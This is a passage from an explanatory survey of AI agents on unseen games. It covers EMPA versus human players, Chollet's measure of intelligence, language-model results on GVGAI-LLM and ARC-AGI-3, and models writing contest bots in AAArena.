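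EMPA makes plans to bring together any two kinds of object that it hasn't yet seen touch. When the player picks something up, EMPA tests the player's contacts again, because a door that was shut before may now open. If it learns how to remove one kind of object, it tries removing every object of that kind, in case that ends the game.

EMPA then uses the most probable description as a forward model and searches ahead in it, discarding states that contain nothing new, as YBCriber did in the 2015 contest. Planners in that contest often failed when the score didn't change for a long time, whereas EMPA derives intermediate rewards from the rules it has learned. If it has inferred that collecting every diamond wins the game, it rewards each diamond collected and, to a lesser degree, each step towards the nearest one.

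EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 of the 90 games, and it beat them on about two-thirds. This range is wide enough to include an agent that needs ten times as many moves as a person, but the gap between EMPA and DDQN is so large that the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact limits. When the researchers replaced EMPA's planned exploration with random actions, it failed to win many of the games, about as often as DDQN did.

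EMPA had several advantages over the human players. It started with a list of objects in which the player and the walls were already identified. It also had the language in which the games were written, so its candidate descriptions nearly always included the right one. Tsividis and colleagues leave open whether the approach would work in games that fit its assumptions less well.

Conditions during play differed too. The game kept running while people thought, but it waited for EMPA, which the researchers allowed up to 24 hours of computing per game. They counted moves, not thinking time. As written, EMPA would probably have failed under GVGAI's 40-millisecond limit.

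### Chollet's argument about skill

Measuring learning speed fits the AI researcher François Chollet's argument in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task is only the output of intelligence. A developer can make a system highly skilled at a task by building in enough knowledge (Chollet's term is "priors") or by giving it enough practice, and the system may still be unable to do anything else. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns its priors and experience into new skills, over a range of tasks and taking into account how unfamiliar those tasks are.

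On this view, a strong record at StarCraft shows little about a program's intelligence, because its author may have spent years on the game or the program may have trained on it for weeks, as AlphaStar did.

In contests on unseen games, nobody can practise the games beforehand because the organisers keep them secret. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws a related distinction. Agents in general game playing and GVGAI reuse a procedure from game to game, whereas what a program learns in mastering one game is tied to that game's controls and goals.

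The reply only partly answers Chollet's argument. Keeping the games secret prevented practice on the particular game, but JinJerry's author could still use general knowledge of GVGAI games when writing it. At 480 simulator calls per move, a GVGAI planner runs through 480,000 simulated steps in a 1,000-step game, while people in the study by Tsividis and colleagues needed several hundred real ones. Most of the entries also don't acquire a skill in Chollet's sense, since they would play a game no better on the hundredth run than on the first.

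Chollet's definition also has critics. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it covers everything people mean by the word. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the more practical concern that tests built on the definition may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle. The same concern applies to GVGAI, where every game takes place on a small grid.

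### Language models with the rules but no simulator

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about games, so they start an arcade game with more prior knowledge than any earlier kind of agent. *GVGAI-LLM* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) tests how well they can use it. At each step, the software gives the model the rules of a GVGAI game in English, a map of the board in text characters, the player's position, the available actions and advice, such as collecting keys to unlock doors. The language model has no forward model and, in the main test, no record of its earlier moves.

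This reverses the conditions of the planning contests, where agents had a simulator but no rules. It is closer to general game playing, although agents there could turn the rules into an exact simulator before the match.

Li and colleagues first ran GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on 118 games. It won about 10 percent of its runs and never won on 477 of the 540 levels. They then tested nine models on six games and compared them with GVGAI's planners and two trained neural networks. The table shows the three strongest language models, with a plain average over the six games in the last column:

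| Agent | Aliens | Boulderdash | Escape | RealSokoban | Sokoban | Zelda | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80% | 0% | 96% | 4% | 68% | 76% | 54% |
| o3-mini | 80% | 0% | 44% | 0% | 52% | 72% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R3.2 | 28% | 0% | 60% | 24% | 56% | 64% | 39% |
| OLETS | 100% | 56% | 68% | 0% | 24% | 76% | 54% |
| Sample MCTS | 100% | 28% | 0% | 0% | 40% | 24% | 32% |
| Sample rolling horizon evolution | 100% | 4% | 24% | 0% | 24% | 36% | 31% |
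| PPO (trained network) | 64% | 0% | 12% | 0% | 12% | 8% | 16% |
| DQN (trained network) | 56% | 0% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 12% |

None of the other six language models won more than 36 percent of its runs in any game. Li and colleagues conclude that the search agents were strongest overall, but Gemini 3 Flash and the search agent OLETS each won 81 of their 150 runs. Their results differed by game. OLETS won 56 percent of its runs of Boulderdash, which combines large levels, fast enemies and boulders that can trap the player, while no language model won any. In Escape, where the player must find a way to the exit, Gemini 3 Flash won 96 percent of its runs and OLETS won 68 percent.

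RealSokoban uses Sokoban's box-pushing rules, but people designed its levels, which require longer plans. DeepSeek-R3.2 won six of 25 runs, while none of the planners or trained networks won any. With only 25 runs per game, the margins of error are wide, and even a model that won none could have a true win rate of up to about 13 percent.

The models often misread the map. Some walked into a wall over and over because a key lay behind it. The longest streak of moves that changed nothing averaged 137 in lost runs and 14 in won runs. Other models lost track of the player when its symbol changed after it picked up a key, although the prompt explained the change. Adding a history of recent moves seemed to help some models and hurt others, but there were too few runs to establish either effect.

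The language models were also slow. DeepSeek's reasoning model took an average of 166 seconds per move and o3-mini typically took 36, whereas MCTS was allowed 0.04. At 166 seconds per move, a 1,000-step game would take almost two days. These models would have been too slow to enter the original contest, and they had far more time per move than the planners did.

All nine models predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so the failure at Boulderdash is weak evidence of what current models could do. Newer models have been tested on other games, where progress in 2026 was very fast.

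### ARC-AGI-3: unseen games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. Much like the people in the study by Tsividis and colleagues, its players have to work out what the controls do, how the objects behave and what counts as winning. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's description of the test, each of the 135 games is played on a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours. A player has at most five keys, an undo action and a way to select a square. Nothing moves until the player acts, so fast reactions don't help.

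The designers tried to limit the value of prior knowledge. The games contain no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures, and no conventions such as green for "go". To check that two games differed, the designers tested whether one program could solve both while being at least 50 percent shorter than two separate solutions. GVGAI's games share a stock of ready-made behaviours, so many might fail such a test. The designers also required that random play win each level, except the easy opening one, no more than once in 10,000 attempts.

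The foundation paid members of the public to try the games, and ten people attempted each one. It kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level on their first encounter. The foundation's claim that people can solve 100 percent of the games means that every game met this standard, though a typical person might fail at many of them.

The score compares the number of actions an agent needs with a human baseline. For each level, the foundation ranks the people who completed it by how few actions they used and takes the one just past the middle. If five people needed 8, 10, 12, 15 and 30 actions, the baseline is 12. People who gave up on the level don't count, so the baseline is stricter than an average over everyone who tried. With baseline *h* and the agent's count *a*, the score for a level is

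S = (h/a)²

up to a maximum of 115 percent. (The printed formula squares the number after applying the cap, which would allow 132 percent, but the accompanying text says 115.) An agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25 percent, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1 percent. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5.

Suppose an agent matches the baseline on the first two levels, takes twice as many actions on the third and fourth, and never finishes the fifth. It scores (1 + 2 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.25) / 15, or about 32 percent, despite completing four of the five levels. Another rule caps a game's score at the weighted share of levels completed, here 10/15, so an agent can't make up for unfinished levels by being very fast on the others.

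The squared penalty works against agents that find solutions by trying everything. The organisers of a 2025 trial contest ranked entries by levels completed and used the number of actions only to break ties. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) calculates that the contest's limits allowed up to 96,000 steps per game. The winner was a neural network that learned which actions change the picture and used those to explore. Both top entries found winning moves largely by chance.

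As with EMPA, the score counts only moves. A model can reason at any length before each one, including by trying out possible futures, without affecting its score.

### The same model with and without help

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the best language model scored 0.5 percent. These are the main results since then:

| Date | System | How it played | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Bare model with a short prompt | 0.5% |
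| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | The foundation's standard harness | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's own harness | 99.9% |
| December 2026 | Tufa Labs' contest entry | Open-source system that runs offline | 72.56% |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | A harness from the provider | 100% |

A harness is the software around a model that manages its memory and tools. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. EconoTimes (2026) lists the two September results side by side, and Faisal (2026) reports the December results in *ARC Prize 2026*.

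In March, the foundation planned to keep harnesses off its official ranking because their designers can build knowledge of the games into them. It had hired researchers to build harnesses using three of the public games, and then tried the harnesses on the others. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0 percent without a harness and 97.1 percent with one from Duke University. In another, it scored 0 with or without the harness. The foundation also refuses to rank anyone on the 25 public games. To show why, it released a program that scores 100 percent on them by replaying human moves. Researchers still use the public set, and *VISTA* (2026), which presents a harness, did so in October.

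*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) credits the 99.9 percent score to OpenAI's harness. The harness does seem to account for the last 37 points, but the earlier rise from under 1 percent to 62.7 percent probably came mostly from better models. The March setup already passed each of the model's replies on to its next turn, so the model could already keep notes.

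GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 100 percent means that it completed every level of every game and, with its faster levels offsetting its slower ones, used no more actions than the human baseline. The foundation had said in March that an AI would beat the test by matching human efficiency on private games it had not seen before.

Comparing costs gives a different result from comparing action counts. The 62.7 percent run cost $26,000, or about $470 per game if it covered all 55 games in the set the foundation uses for such tests. Human testers received $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved.

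In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) quotes the foundation's announcement that the model surpassed human performance on 96 percent of levels. According to the announcement, Astra wrote itself compact notes on each game, such as the current level, the positions of moving parts and what each control did. EMPA also writes down a game's rules and plans with them, but it uses a language its designers gave it, while Astra made up its own notation. Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued that AI needs such explicit models, finds the result impressive but doubts that it proves general intelligence. He considers it unknown how robust the ability is outside tests like this one.

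### Language models as the authors of agents

A language model can also take part in a contest by writing the agent instead of playing. Its slow responses then don't matter, because it finishes before the match starts. *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of this kind, AAArena, built from the Tsinghua University Agent Competition, where contestants write programs for a new game each year. AAArena includes 12 of the past games and 1,920 archived programs from human entrants.

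The language model gets the rules, the software needed to write a program, and the source code of the entry ranked 40th. It can't read the other entries. It may play up to 128 test matches against opponents it chooses and study the recordings. It may also run its program against the whole archive up to 16 times to learn its rating and rank. It edits the code between these tests, and its final result is the best of its runs against the whole archive.

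Claude Opus 5.5, using Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, took first place in six of the 12 games. GPT-6 Sol and GLM-5.3 each took first in four, Qwen 3.8 in three, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in two, and LongCat 2.0 in one. All of these first places came in the same six games:

| Game | Type | Size of the rules | Archived programs | Best rank by any model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacman | Maze | 1,127 | 44 | 1 |
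| SnakeGo | Territory | 1,538 | 141 | 1 |
| Rollman | Maze chase | 1,539 | 64 | 1 |
| MoneCraft | Mining | 1,823 | 112 | 1 |
| AntWar | Tower defence | 2,160 | 114 | 5 |
| LostSpace | Survival | 2,297 | 111 | 1 |
| AquaWar | Combat with hidden identities | 2,531 | 170 | 1 |
| Generals | Conquest | 2,683 | 197 | 10 |
| Dorado | Mining and combat | 4,241 | 323 | 2 |
| Miracle | Combat on a hexagonal grid | 4,391 | 253 | 6 |
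| LOTA | Hero combat | 4,513 | 200 | 15 |
| AntWar2 | Tower defence | 6,368 | 191 | 5 |

The length of a game's rules is the number of elements in a formal version of them, which is 1,551 for chess. Yang and colleagues point out that the models generally did worse in games with longer rules. But each of the six games with the longest rules also has more archived programs than any of the other six, so the models had more rivals to overtake. Twelve games are too few to separate the two explanations.

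In Dorado, for example, players upgrade heroes and send them to mine gold and attack the enemy's base. GLM-5.3's early programs for the game ranked between 41st and 29th. The model reached 14th by spreading its heroes across the mines (extra heroes in the same mine bring no extra gold), no longer counting dead miners and keeping track of when each mine was open. Concentrating the upgrades on two heroes took it to third, and a more cautious rule for counterattacks took it to second. Other changes made the program much worse, and one dropped it to 46th, so the model went back to its best version and tried something else.

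The recordings helped GLM-5.3. When it was told only whether it had won each test match, it finished 11th instead of first in Pacman, 22nd instead of ninth in AntWar and 23rd instead of 15th in Miracle. Tripling the number of tests helped less. In four games where it had done poorly, it moved up a few places in two and stayed in the same place in the other two.

Yang and colleagues also sorted the code of the 84 best programs by method. On average, hand-written rules and hand-weighted scores made up 79 percent of the decision code, and path-finding and similar searches another 13 percent. Code that simulated future moves made up more than a tenth of the total in only seven programs. The models mostly wrote the kind of scripted bot that has long done well in StarCraft.

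In the older contests, an agent's rank partly reflected its author's skill and working time, which made it harder to compare methods. AAArena is designed to measure the author. But human entrants probably worked under tighter limits, since the models had no cap on computing time or the number of edits. Opus 5.5 processed about 737 million tokens (short pieces of text) over the 12 games.

First place also means a little less than it seems to. A program can rank first without beating the human leader head-to-head, because the rank comes from an estimated rating. The models also tuned their programs against the same archived opponents that decided the final rank, and those opponents couldn't adapt. The StarCraft bot LastOrder had a similar advantage in its developers' tests against the previous year's entrants, and it did much worse against new ones.
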